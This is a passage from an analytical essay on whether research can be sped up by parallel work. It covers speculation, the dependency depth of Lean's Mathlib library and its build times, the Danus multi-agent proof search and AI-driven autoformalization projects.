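The theorem on decisions uses an environment that Liu and colleagues designed for the purpose. An agent sees two circuits and must commit to one. Its reward depends on how deep into that circuit it can find a gate that is on, so it must judge which circuit stays on to a greater depth. Earlier researchers had proved that even roughly estimating this depth is P-complete, so a fast parallel method that always chose well would solve a P-complete problem. Some decision problems are therefore inherently serial if NC ≠ P, but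 Liu and colleagues only conjecture that such problems are common.

The argument about mathematical questions is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that the solution to a school mathematics problem forms a dependency graph of arithmetic steps, much like the Circuit Value Problem with numbers instead of true/false values. But a P-complete problem can have many easy instances, and school problems usually take only a few steps.

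They also cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which language models did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among shorter attempts, when both used the same total amount of text. This is good evidence that repeating a short attempt many times is a poor substitute for a longer one. We can't conclude much from it about better-organised parallel work, because the attempts in a majority vote never use each other's partial results.

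Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers the worst case. A parallel method may handle most instances that arise in practice, or give good enough approximate answers.

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) tested whether models could decide if a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". This problem is P-complete in general, so under standard assumptions no network of fixed depth can solve every case. But on computer-generated problems, models with enough layers did almost as well when they answered immediately as when they wrote out each step. They still had to write out the steps for problems that needed longer deductions than those in training, which went up to six steps.

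Long deductions are also rare in randomly generated problems, where the number of paths falls exponentially with path length. Vompa and Tammet had to balance their data by depth to include enough long deductions. In a random sample without this balancing, the serial limit would have mattered even less.

### Starting before the inputs are known

If a team can't find a procedure with a shorter chain, it can still speculate by guessing a task's inputs, starting the task early and discarding the result if the guess was wrong.

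Suppose a team has to run ten experiments, each with three possible outcomes, and the design of each depends on all the outcomes before it. Running them one at a time takes ten rounds. To finish in one round, the team has to run every experiment it might need, which means one version of the first, three of the second, nine of the third and so on, up to 19,683 versions of the tenth. The total is 29,524 experiments, and the team uses the results of only ten.

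Looking only two steps ahead takes far fewer experiments. In each round, the team runs the next experiment together with three versions of the one after it, and by the end of the round the team knows which version to keep. That takes four experiments per round, or 20 in five rounds. The table shows the plan that uses the fewest experiments for each of several numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | Experiments in total | Most experiments at once |
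|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 34 | 13 |
| 3 | 66 | 40 |
| 2 | 242 | 121 |
| 1 | 29,524 | 29,524 |

When each experiment has three possible outcomes, doubling the speed takes twice as many experiments in total, which may be worthwhile for a team in a hurry. But the number of experiments per round grows exponentially with the number of steps covered. With k possible outcomes, looking d steps ahead takes (k^d − 1)/(k − 1) experiments per round. If there are three outcomes and each worker runs one experiment at a time, a thousand workers can cover six steps per round and a million can cover 13, so having a thousand times as many workers only about doubles the speed of a long chain.

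A team that predicts results well can run only the path it expects. It starts all ten experiments at once and designs each on the assumption that the earlier ones will turn out as predicted. The results are valid up to and including the first surprise, and the team restarts from there with new predictions. Suppose each prediction is right with probability p. Each of the first nine experiments then has a 1 − p chance of adding a round, so the team needs 1 + 9(1 − p) rounds on average. A surprise in the first experiment wastes the nine after it, a surprise in the second wastes eight, and so on, so the team runs 10 + 45(1 − p) experiments on average.

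| Chance that a prediction is right | Average rounds | Average experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (pure guessing) | 7 | 40 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 19 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 10.5 |

With 90% accuracy, the team needs about two rounds and 14.5 experiments on average. Guaranteeing two rounds without any predictions takes 242.

Speculation also takes relatively little extra work when different histories lead to the same next step. If the design of each experiment depends only on the outcome of the previous one, each experiment after the first has only three possible versions, and the team can run all 28 in a single round. Greenlaw and colleagues describe the same idea for computers that keep very little information as they run. One group of processors runs the first half of a computation while others run the second half from every state the machine could be in at the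 midpoint. Like the savings calculation, this works only if a short summary of the past is enough to continue.

All these plans require enough equipment. If every experiment needs the same machine, the five-round plan takes twice as long as running the experiments one at a time, because the machine runs 20 experiments instead of ten. The plans that cover every branch also require someone to list the possible outcomes in advance, and an unexpected result can make every prepared follow-up useless.

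Speculation is therefore most useful when people are fairly sure of the result, as with a software test that nearly always passes. A mathematician who relies on an unproved lemma takes a similar risk. In research, speculation probably helps least with the experiments that matter most, since a team often runs an experiment because it can't predict the outcome.

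## How deep are the dependency graphs of formal proofs?

A published proof names only some of the results it relies on, and readers fill in the rest from memory. A formal proof is written in a language that a computer checks step by step, so it can't leave any of them out. Mathematicians have written hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems this way, enough to draw the dependency graph of a large part of mathematics and measure its longest chain.

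### How Lean records what a proof needs

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Users mostly write a proof as a script of commands such as "simplify this expression" or "rewrite it using that equation". Lean expands the script into a proof term, an expression that contains every step in full, then checks the term.

The proof term must name every earlier definition and theorem it relies on, so anyone can read the dependencies off it. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) mapped these dependencies for Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics written in Lean, as it stood on 2 February 2026. Their graph has one point for each declaration (Lean's word for a named definition, theorem or similar item) and one arrow for each name that appears in it. The arrows point from a theorem to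 what it needs, but reversing them all doesn't change the length of a chain.

One theorem in the graph states that no natural number is less than itself. To prove it, a mathematician would cite only the fact that n + 1 is never less than or equal to n. Lean also records dependencies on the meaning of the symbol "<" and on the rule that applies the symbol to natural numbers. Lean inserts such references automatically, and they make up 74.2% of the arrows in Mathlib.

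Teams that formalize a long proof often start from a "blueprint", a hand-drawn diagram of the main statements and what each one uses. This diagram looks different from Lean's graph of the same mathematics. For a few basic facts about lists, Li and colleagues show a blueprint with four points, while Lean's graph has seven.

### Three depths for one library

Li and colleagues measured Mathlib's depth for three kinds of task: declarations, files and namespaces. A file holds many declarations and must import another file before using anything in it. A namespace groups declarations whose names start the same way.

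| What counts as one task | Tasks | Arrows | Reported depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 7,563 | 23,570 | 153 |
| Declaration | 308,129 | 8,436,366 | 84 |
| Namespace | 10,097 | 332,081 | 8 |

The longest chain of files has 154 files, because 153 is the number of arrows between them. The figure of 84 is the number of layers, which is also the number of declarations in the longest chain of declarations. The chain of files starts from a small tool that checks how the library's folders depend on each other, passes through logic, topology, measure theory and special functions, and ends at a theorem about prime numbers in arithmetic progressions.

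Splitting tasks into smaller ones can shorten the longest chain of dependencies. Suppose a library has 100 files, each with two theorems, P and Q. Each P needs the Q from the previous file, and no Q needs anything. The longest chain of theorems has only two theorems, but the longest chain of files has 100, because every file imports the one before. If Lean finishes each file before starting the next, the library takes a hundred times as long as one file, even though the proofs don't require the files to be checked in sequence.

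Grouping can also hide depth, since a chain of fifty lemmas in one file counts as a single task. In Mathlib, grouping seems to add more depth than it hides. In half of all imports, the importing file uses at most 1.6% of the declarations in the file it imports.

Mathlib's parallelism depends heavily on whether each file or each declaration counts as a task. If every task took equally long, the parallelism would be about 49 for files (7,563/154) and about 3,700 for declarations (308,129/84).

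The depth of 8 for namespaces isn't really comparable with the other two, because namespaces can depend on each other in loops. For example, some theorems about integers use facts about natural numbers, and vice versa. A single group contains 58% of all namespaces, each depending on every other, directly or indirectly. A graph with loops has no longest chain until each such group is merged into one point. The resulting depth describes how people name things and can't be used to plan the order of the work.

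Li and colleagues argue that the depth of the file graph reflects logical necessity, because the graph keeps almost the same shape after they remove its redundant imports (17.5% of the total). An import is redundant if it brings in only what a file already gets by a longer route. But removing redundant imports can't shorten the longest chain of any graph, even that of a badly organised library, because a chain that uses one could be made longer by taking the other route. A better test is to remove imports that no theorem needs, which Mathlib's contributors had already tried in 2021.

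### From counting files to timing them

Compiling a Lean file means processing it and checking its proofs, and some files take far longer than others. Li and colleagues therefore define a "build graph" that labels each file with its compilation time in seconds.

The critical path is the slowest chain, so it can have fewer files than the deepest chain. For example, three files that take 1, 6 and 1 seconds take longer than five one-second files. But it can't have more files than the deepest chain, which has 154. The paper gives the critical path as 161 files, so the two numbers can't come from the same graph. The paper also lists 47,201 imports for the build graph, twice as many as for the file graph. The most likely explanation is that two tools collected the imports in different ways.

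The paper reports a "parallelism ratio" of 22.4, calculated as 7,563/161, but that division gives about 47. A ratio of 22.4 would make sense as total seconds divided by seconds on the critical path, if files on the path take about twice as long as the average file. The published numbers are not enough to confirm this. Either way, the parallelism is probably in the tens when Lean compiles Mathlib file by file.

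### The long pole

In September 2021, when Mathlib still used Lean 3, *The long pole in mathlib* (Morrison, 2021) combined each file's compilation time with its imports to find the slowest chain of dependencies. The chain had about 125 files and would have taken 54.6 minutes to compile even with unlimited processors. It ended with a file about the number π, which could only be compiled after unique factorization, finite-dimensional vector spaces, inner products and most of integration theory.

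Much of this was unnecessary. Nothing about π requires the theory of finite-dimensional vector spaces, and Morrison proposed a change that removed the dependency and cut the chain to 51.6 minutes. Two more changes brought it down to 46.5 minutes, 15% less than at the start, all within a day. These figures were calculated rather than measured by timing builds, and Morrison warned that the changes probably still had missing imports to fix.

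Another contributor, Mario Carneiro, wrote a script that lists the files whose contents a theorem actually uses. The proof that π lies between 3.141592 and 3.141593 needed far fewer files than the π file as a whole. The others were needed for Wallis's and Leibniz's formulas for π. Carneiro suggested that the bounds and the formulas shouldn't be in the same file.

Heather Macbeth pointed out that a different proof of Wallis's formula would avoid integration. Morrison didn't think it was worth changing a mathematical argument just to shorten the chain, unless the new argument was better in its own right. So part of the 46.5 minutes came from the contributors' preferred proofs, and a team that put speed first could have cut it further.

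Later changes brought smaller gains. Rémy Degenne reorganised the library so that most of measure theory no longer depended on derivatives, and was surprised that the estimate fell only from 45.9 to 43.6 minutes. The drop was probably small because another chain of dependencies was nearly as long. Similarly, speeding up experiment B in the seven-task project saves no time if C takes as long as before.

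Morrison also simulated builds with a limited number of processors and several rules for choosing the next file. The choice of rule changed the total time by no more than about 10%, and picking a file at random did nearly as well as the best rule. Graham's worst case, in which one greedy schedule takes nearly twice as long as another, didn't occur.

Even the shortened chain probably overstated the span, because Lean 3 could start on a file while still checking proofs in the files it imported. Alex Best confirmed this with two small files, the first containing a lemma that took 20 seconds to check. Lean began work on the second file about ten seconds before it finished the lemma.

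### What reusing lemmas does to work and span

Mathematicians prove a lemma once and then cite it by name. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measures how much writing this saves in Mathlib, using two lengths for each declaration. The wrapped length is the number of symbols in the declaration as written. The unwrapped length is the number of symbols after replacing every name with what it stands for, until only basic symbols remain.

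In Mathlib, wrapped length stays roughly constant with depth, while unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level. The longest declaration, a result in algebraic geometry, would expand to about 10^104 symbols.

To see what this means for work and span, suppose a proof has ten lemmas. The first takes an hour to check. Each of the others uses the previous lemma twice and adds new steps that take an hour to check.

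| | Check each lemma once | Repeat its proof at every use |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 hours | 1,023 hours |
| Span | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Parallelism | 1 | about 102 |

Reuse cuts the work a hundredfold but doesn't change the span, because the extra copies of a proof could all have run in parallel. It also lowers the parallelism, the ratio of work to span, so a high ratio isn't always better. Without reuse, the parallelism is 102, but the proof needs 512 workers at its busiest to finish no sooner than one worker who saves and reuses results.

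Reuse can even lengthen the span if people derive a simple fact from a powerful theorem that is already available. In 2021, the proof in Mathlib that the exponential function is continuous relied on first proving that it has a derivative. This was convenient for the proof's author, but it made every result that needed continuity depend on calculus. Degenne replaced that proof with a direct one.

### A theorem deeper than a library

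Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMATHEORIA*, used AI agents to write Lean proofs for part of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and its original proof spans hundreds of papers and books. Their library has more than 994,000 lines and took about seven months to build. They report a dependency graph depth of 430 for the Feit–Thompson theorem and 458 for the Bender–Suzuki theorem, both parts of the classification. The Feit–Thompson theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it can be built up in steps from commutative groups.

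Bender–Suzuki depends on 30,298 declarations, about a tenth as many as there are in Mathlib, yet its reported depth is more than five times Mathlib's 84. This isn't a contradiction, because the theorem isn't part of the version of Mathlib that Li and colleagues measured. (Under a single counting rule, no theorem can be deeper than a library that contains it.)

Part of the difference may be real. A general library grows mostly in breadth, as people add new subjects to a shared foundation, and 44.8% of Mathlib's theorems are not cited by any other declaration. A library built to prove one difficult theorem is more likely to need long chains of dependencies.

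The rest may come from how people divide and count the steps. Splitting one long proof into a chain of lemmas adds depth without changing the mathematics. Lean also generates small helper declarations automatically, and a count can include or ignore them. Some counts trace dependencies down to the axioms, while others include only those within the project.

Loops are another source of disagreement. Even in Mathlib's declaration graph, Li and colleagues found 4,713 pairs of declarations that refer to each other, such as the type of natural numbers and the operation that adds one. Finding a longest chain requires merging each pair or dropping one of its arrows. A *Technical Report* on a later version of Mathlib and nine related projects describes a graph with more kinds of reference, where one loop contains 2,980 declarations from basic algebra. Merging that loop into a single point would hide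 every chain inside it.

The compression measurements suggest that 84 is too low a depth for Mathlib to compare with Bender–Suzuki's 458. If unwrapped length doubles at each level, it takes about 345 levels to reach 10^104 symbols. With 84 levels, it would have to grow about 17-fold at each one. The longest declaration may not follow the general trend, but Aksenov and colleagues' figures are easier to explain if Mathlib has chains of several hundred declarations. Bender–Suzuki might then be only somewhat deeper than Mathlib, or no deeper. To find out, someone would have to run the same script on both libraries.

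### Checking every proof at the same time

In all these depths, a theorem counts as a single task, but it consists of a statement and a proof. If theorem B cites theorem A, a computer checking B needs A's statement but not A's proof, so it can check B before A's proof has been checked.

Once the definitions and statements are fixed, every proof can be checked at the same time. For example, consider a chain of 100 theorems in which each proof cites the theorem before it. If reading a statement takes one second and checking a proof takes a minute, working through the theorems in order takes about 102 minutes. With enough processors, a computer could read the statements one after another in 100 seconds and then check all 100 proofs at once, finishing in 2 minutes 40 seconds. The span is now the time to process the longest chain of definitions and statements, plus at most the time to check the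 slowest proof.

If B's proof cites A, it shows only that B is true if A is, so if A's proof fails, B is unproven even though its own check succeeded. The computer also has to make sure that the citations don't form a loop. If the two proofs cite each other, both would pass their own checks, but neither A nor B would be proven. Checking for loops takes little time compared with checking the proofs.

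Li and colleagues sorted Mathlib's dependencies by where each reference occurs, which indicates how many of them no longer constrain the order of work if the statements are written first. The *Technical Report* gives the same breakdown for its own graph.

| Where the reference occurs | Li and colleagues | *Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the statement | 8.1% | 33% |
| Only in the proof | 43.9% | 41% |
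| In both | 48.0% | 26% |

A reference that occurs only in a theorem's proof can delay the check of that proof but nothing else. The two studies nearly agree on the share of such references, although they disagree widely on the other two shares. The 43.9% is somewhat too high here, because it counts the body of a definition as its "proof", and later theorems often depend on that body. But theorems account for 89% of all the arrows, so even if every arrow from other declarations were proof-only, about a third of Mathlib's arrows would still come purely from the proofs of theorems.

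The remaining references still impose an order. Lean stores a "height" for each ordinary definition, which shows how many layers of other definitions are beneath it. The median height in Mathlib is 7 and the maximum is 60, with the highest values all in measure theory. Adding processors can't remove these layers, though each may take very little time.

All this applies to existing proofs. A mathematician still looking for a proof often doesn't know which lemmas to state.

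### How Lean builds run now

Lean 4 initially lacked Lean 3's ability to check separate theorems in parallel, but Sebastian Ullrich, one of its developers, later restored it. In April 2025, Limperg (*Better Mathlib build scaling on v4.19.0-rc2*) timed full builds of Mathlib on rented machines with the new version of Lean and the previous one.

| Processor cores | Earlier version | With theorem-level parallelism |
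|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 min 15 s | 30 min 17 s |
| 32 | 19 min 36 s | 17 min 58 s |
| 64 | 16 min 1 s | 12 min 49 s |
| 96 | not given | 11 min 38 s |
| 192 | not given | 12 min 51 s |

With 16 cores, the change made no difference, because there was already enough work to keep them all busy. With 64 cores, it cut the time by a fifth. The theory predicts this for a change that shortens the span without changing the work.

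We can estimate the span by fitting Blumofe's approximation, T1/P + T∞, to the times for 16 and 64 cores. That gives about 11 minutes for the earlier version and 7 minutes for the new one. The estimate is rough, since the same calculation gives more total work for the new version, and extra overhead may not explain the whole difference. The formula also predicts about 9 minutes for 192 cores, but the build took nearly 13, longer than with 96. Some overhead that the formula leaves out must grow with the number of cores.

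*A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Lean could build Mathlib, which had more than 9,000 files, in 9 minutes 30 seconds on a single server processor. An average of 23 cores were busy, for about 219 core-minutes of work. The span can't be longer than the build time, so the parallelism must be at least 23.

Other libraries may allow more parallelism than Mathlib. Li and colleagues report that Huch and Wenzel built the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection for the proof assistant Isabelle, more than 100 times faster by running the builds in parallel. The archive consists of separate contributions from many authors, so its dependency graph is probably wider relative to its depth than Mathlib's.

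Ullrich also describes a newer feature of Lean, the module system, which separates what a file shares with others from what it keeps private. Proofs are always private, so an author who repairs a proof without changing its statement shouldn't have to wait for Lean to rebuild every dependent file. For day-to-day work on the library, this may save more time than extra cores, since most edits then require rebuilding one file instead of a chain of 150.

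## Does the depth of a finished proof show how long it takes to find one?

The depth of a finished proof is a poor guide to how long it took to find. The graph of a proof shows its logical order, in which every lemma comes after the lemmas its proof uses. Mathematicians rarely find the lemmas in that order. They may start with the last one, or spend months on an approach that the published version omits. The search therefore has its own dependency graph, whose longest chain can be longer or shorter than the proof's.

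### Logical order and order of discovery

Dead ends add work to a search, but they don't always add span. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to prove a theorem, only one succeeds, and each takes a week to try. One mathematician needs 5.5 weeks on average, while ten working in parallel need one week. Dead ends lengthen the span only when nobody would have thought of the next approach without seeing the last one fail. The finished proof has no arrow for that dependency because it leaves out the failed attempt.

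A missing definition can hold up everyone, because nobody can state the lemmas that depend on it. Even when the definitions are in place, a team may be able to prove hundreds of lemmas without knowing which ones lead to the theorem.

But mathematicians can save time by proving lemmas conditionally. Someone who suspects lemma A is true can prove "if A, then B" while a colleague works on A. Suppose a proof is a chain of eight lemmas that each take a week. Proving them in order takes eight weeks. If someone guesses all eight statements at the start, eight mathematicians can each prove one lemma, assuming the one before it, and finish in a week.

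This is a form of speculation, but a wrong guess wastes less work here than in a series of experiments. If the third lemma turns out to be false, the team loses only its attempt to prove the third from the second and its proof of the fourth from the third. The other six results still stand. If somebody finds a true statement to replace the third lemma, two new proofs complete the chain, and two people can write them at the same time.

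Mathematicians also work from both ends, looking for consequences of what they know and for statements that would imply the theorem. Suppose a proof has six steps, with ten plausible choices at each. If they work only forwards, they may have to try up to a million sequences. If they work three steps from each end, they have about a thousand to try on each side, though they must also find where the two sides meet. Two people can also work on the two halves at the same time.

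### How Danus searches for a proof

Few mathematicians keep a full record of their search for a proof, but some AI systems do. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that work on mathematical research problems and store every result they accept in a dependency graph.

A main agent plans the search and assigns tasks, but does no mathematics itself. Three to nine workers each take one claim at a time, such as a lemma or a possible counterexample, write a proof, and submit it to a verifier. The verifier is a fresh copy of a language model that can read the proof and the results it cites, but not the reasoning that led to the proof. The worker revises any proof the verifier rejects. When the verifier accepts a proof, the claim becomes a "fact" and joins the fact graph, with an arrow from every earlier fact that the proof uses.

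Other workers can then use the fact without going through its proof again. If a fact turns out to be wrong, the system deletes it along with everything that depends on it. Separately from the graph, workers also share a memory of plans, counterexamples and failed attempts.

Every hour or two, the main agent reads the workers' logs, sums up the state of the search and reassigns the workers, sometimes after consulting a stronger and more expensive model. Some workers try to prove the target theorem while others try to refute it. The run ends when the graph contains a proof or a refutation.

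The proofs are in English, not Lean, so a "verified" fact is one that a language model has accepted, which is a weaker guarantee than a formal check.

### Was the matroid run limited by workers or by depth?

The largest run that Liu, Gao and colleagues describe was about matroids, abstract structures that capture what it means for a set of vectors to be independent. Some matroids come from geometric spaces, and each of those spaces has a tangent bundle, made up of the directions one can move in from each point. The task was to construct a counterpart of the tangent bundle for every matroid, including those that don't come from a space. The mathematician Ronnie Cheng had already done this, but his paper wasn't public and the team kept it from the system.

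Seven workers produced 3,157 facts in about five days. The longest chain had 54 facts, and 664 facts supported the final theorem. If we treat every fact as a task of equal length, we can calculate the parallelism.

| | Whole search | Facts that support the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3,157 | 664 |
| Longest chain | 54 | at most 54 |
| Parallelism | about 58 | at least 12 |
| Facts per worker | about 451 | about 95 |

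The parallelism of the proof may be higher than 12, because the chain of 54 may include facts that the theorem doesn't need.

With the work shared equally, each worker had to prove about 451 facts one after another, more than eight times the length of the longest chain. Counted in facts, the number of workers, not the depth, limited the run's speed. By the greedy bound, even the worst choice of tasks would have raised this number only from 451 to about 497.

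Cheng, Liu and Gao (2026) report in *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications* that the system was active for about 50 hours over those five days. Its seven workers therefore had about 350 hours between them, or 6.7 minutes per fact. Shurui Liu, who worked on Danus, gives a figure of around ten minutes per fact in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). At these rates, the chain of 54 facts takes roughly six to nine hours, so an unlimited number of workers could in theory have built the whole graph in that time.

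Seven workers who knew from the start which 664 facts to prove would have needed about 10 to 16 hours at 6.7 minutes per fact. The system took 50, so most of its time went into finding out what to prove. (Shurui Liu counts only 499 necessary facts. The larger figure includes parts of an earlier version of the theorem that the paper proves again, which may explain the difference.)

### What the calculation leaves out

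The calculation assumes that all facts take equally long. If a few took many hours, the critical path could take much longer than nine hours.

The depth of a finished proof also leaves out failed attempts. The shared memory of the matroid run lists 636 proof attempts, 496 obstacles, 151 counterexamples and 25 dead ends. In a smaller run on a different problem, Danus recorded 63 facts and 239 failed paths. A worker may have proposed a lemma only because a counterexample ruled out a simpler one, but the fact graph has no arrow from the counterexample to the lemma.

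The main agent's plans form another chain, because each draws on what the workers learned under the one before. At one new plan every one to two hours, 50 hours allow 25 to 50 plans. If the search needed 25 rounds of planning, it would have taken at least 25 hours with any number of workers, unless the rounds became shorter. This seems to me the most serious omission, because it could make the span several times longer than the fact graph suggests.

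A larger team would also have produced a different graph. Cheng, Liu and Gao sorted the 2,493 facts that the theorem didn't need.

| Type of unused fact | Number |
|---|---|
| Background calculations and simple cases | 849 |
| Other attempts to extend the result to integers | 587 |
| Conditional results ("if this holds, then that follows") | 562 |
| Alternative proofs | 229 |
| Known results restated in the project's notation | 178 |
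| Other | 88 |

Extra workers might have found the 664 useful facts sooner, or they might have added mainly to this table. The 562 conditional results make up 18% of everything the system proved. Cheng, Liu and Gao consider them useful for exploration, but none ended up in the final proof.

Finally, part of the job had to wait for people. After Danus reported that it had finished, the mathematicians noticed that it had solved a version of the problem that allowed fractions instead of the integer version they wanted. The system resumed work, and 109 of the supporting facts belong to the step from fractions to integers. Cheng, Liu and Gao partly blame ambiguous notation in their instructions for the mix-up. Removing this delay would have taken a clearer prompt rather than more workers.

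### Deep proofs, shallow proofs and search time

The other runs make it possible to test whether depth predicts search time.

| Problem | Workers | Facts | Longest chain | Facts that support the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the Matryoshka numbers | 5 | 100 | 15 | 37 |
| Symmetry of singularities | 7 | 687 | 21 | about 10 |
| Tangent classes of matroids | 7 | 3,157 | 54 | 664 |

The Matryoshka numbers are a sequence that comes up in the mathematics of cosmology. In about 90 minutes, Danus proved a conjecture about how fast they grow, with a single proof attempt and no dead ends. Each worker had about 20 facts to prove, and the longest chain of dependent facts had 15, so depth limited the speed nearly as much as the number of workers did. If all facts took equally long, unlimited workers would have saved at most a quarter of the time.

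The matroid graph was 3.6 times as deep as the Matryoshka graph (54 versus 15), but the search took about 33 times as long (about 50 active hours versus 90 minutes). If search time were proportional to depth, the matroid run would have taken 5.4 hours.

The singularity run is an even clearer example. The problem was to show that certain sharp points on a surface have a hidden symmetry exactly when they satisfy a geometric condition. Danus produced 687 facts in chains of up to 21, but only about ten supported the theorem. Ten facts can't contain a chain of 21, so at least half of the search's longest chain lay outside the proof. Someone who saw only the proof wouldn't know about the other facts, the 91 proof attempts or the 49 counterexamples.

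Pharos, the successor to Danus, uses a stronger model and gives each worker harder claims, which take one to two hours each. Shurui Liu reports that it found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry in just under 20 hours. It verified 273 facts, and the final proof uses four. Even if those four form a single chain, proving them accounts for only four to eight of those hours. Pharos explored seven routes, and the final proof combines ideas from two of them, so the successful route probably became apparent only after workers had explored both.

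In a second run, experts gave Pharos hints at the start, and it found the same proof, with the same depth, in 11 hours 38 minutes, about 42% less time than in the first run. With only one run of each kind, some of the difference may be luck, but it fits the idea that the time went into choosing a route.

### Missing ideas and slow checking

Parallel search did help Danus. Its predecessor, Rethlas, which uses a single worker and verifier, failed three times on the matroid problem with the same models in those roles. Danus also had a planner, a stronger model to consult and more computing time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding workers.

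But extra workers didn't help when the system lacked an idea. One problem was about foliations, which divide a geometric space into layers. Danus split it into five cases and solved three with a method that the mathematicians hadn't expected. It got stuck on the other two, which the mathematicians considered easier, until a mathematician suggested a suitable technique. Liu, Gao and colleagues conclude that more workers help when a path to the solution already exists and the workers only have to find it. They say the system keeps repeating itself without making progress when the solution requires an idea that no single call to the model would propose.

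They base this on a handful of cases and didn't rerun a problem with different numbers of workers. Still, it makes sense for workers that are copies of one model. If each had an independent 1% chance of thinking of the missing idea, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred workers would think of it. But if the model never thinks of it, adding workers doesn't help. Danus runs about half its workers at a lower effort setting, partly to make their reasoning more varied.

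Checking is a separate bottleneck. Results that Danus produced in a day or two typically took experts a week or two to check. If a search takes one day and the check takes seven, an instant search would shorten the process from eight days to seven. While checking the singularity proof, experts traced a mistake to a faulty definition in a published source, and Danus had to delete 23 facts and rebuild part of the argument.

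Better automatic checking could shorten this stage. Shurui Liu describes OSVerify, in which one agent looks for possible errors and another decides whether they are real. It found an error in a draft number theory proof after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found nothing. This is encouraging for OSVerify, but the earlier misses suggest that it isn't yet safe to skip human checking when an AI checker finds no errors.

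### Proofs with a plan

A team formalizing a proof that already exists on paper can plan the work with a blueprint, which lists the proof's main statements and shows which are finished in Lean. *DAPS* (2026) collected 53 blueprints from public projects. The median blueprint has 35 statements, and the largest has 525.

Writing a blueprint takes substantial work. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a team that briefly tried to work directly from a 30-page proof, then divided it into 179 lemmas instead. For *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021), the formalizers wrote out steps left out of the paper as obvious and rearranged some proofs into a more convenient order. That formalization took from January to July 2022.

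Once the blueprint exists, conditional proof becomes routine. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a contributor can prove the last lemma from earlier ones that nobody has formalized yet. There's little risk that an earlier lemma is false, because a proof of it already exists on paper. When Terence Tao organized the formalization of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, he posted lists of open tasks and volunteers claimed them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a volunteer could prove one lemma without understanding the whole argument.

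Someone still has to keep track of what remains unproved. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) warns that a blueprint can show a theorem as complete when its Lean version is weaker than the original or assumes results that nobody has proved. The team wrote a program to look for such cases.

AI agents can now carry out plans of this kind very quickly. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 agents to formalize a combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. That is the total for the whole run, not the number working at once. Some agents wrote each chapter's definitions and statements, leaving the proofs for others to fill in. The table compares this with other projects.

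| Project | Who did the work | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook in Lean | about 30,000 AI agents | one week | 340 main theorems and definitions, 130,000 lines |
| *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) | an AI agent with human guidance | 24 active days | 806 results, 85,472 lines |
| Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project* | over 50 people with automated provers | September 2024 to April 2025 | 22 million yes-or-no questions |

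The combinatorics agents wrote about 18,600 lines a day and the topology agent about 3,600. The comparison is loose because the languages and books differ, but thousands of extra agents clearly didn't bring a thousandfold speed-up. About 16% of the agents stopped because something else had to be fixed first. The system didn't track dependencies between tasks, so it put blocked tasks back in the queue. Finished work also had to pass through a single queue before joining the shared library, and some of it was out of date by the time its turn came.

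Wrong definitions caused the most trouble. The agents wrote two incompatible, faulty versions of a procedure for rearranging tables of numbers. They kept proving lemmas that held for the faulty versions, and when a lemma was false, they reported it without tracing the cause. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which an agent maps a textbook's dependencies before anyone writes Lean code and the basic definitions come first. Even so, one rule of logic initially lacked two conditions from the book, and Lean accepted a version that allowed false conclusions.

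The plan can also change. *LeanMarathon* (2026) divides a research paper into a dependency graph that agents revise as they go, so that many short tasks can run in parallel and a failure affects only part of the job. It formalized all seven target theorems from two recent papers.

Participants in the Equational Theories Project set out to determine, for every pair of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x∘y = y∘x, whether one law implies the other. They had a complete list of questions but, as Bolan and colleagues explain, couldn't prepare a blueprint because nobody knew the proofs. Most questions could be worked on in parallel, and because some answers settle other questions, contributors had to formalize only about 600,000 of the 22 million. Contributors claimed tasks on a website, and programs answered most of the questions quickly.

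About two dozen questions needed constructions of their own. The hardest took several months to answer and formalize, although the final proof is just over 4,000 lines of Lean. At the textbook project's rate, agents would write that many lines in about five hours.

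## What do engineering projects show about critical paths?

Engineers usually know most of a project's tasks before work begins, so they can calculate its critical path then. Project managers have done this since the late 1950s and have learned how hard it is to finish a project as early as the calculation allows. Teams of AI agents that write software have recently run into some of the same obstacles.

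### The critical path method

In 1956 the chemical company DuPont began looking for ways to plan its engineering projects by computer. Kelley and Walker (1959) describe the resulting method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*. For each job, a planner asks what comes immediately before and after it, and what can run at the same time. The planner adds dates only after answering these questions. According to Weaver (2014), the term "critical path" came from the team behind PERT, a similar system that the US Navy developed at about the same time.

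The calculation goes through the dependency graph twice. The forward pass, already used to find the span, gives each task's earliest start and finish. The backward pass begins at the project's finishing date and finds the latest each task can finish without delaying the project. In the seven-task project, G must start by the end of day 12, F by the end of day 7 and E by the end of day 5, so B and C must both finish by the end of day 5.

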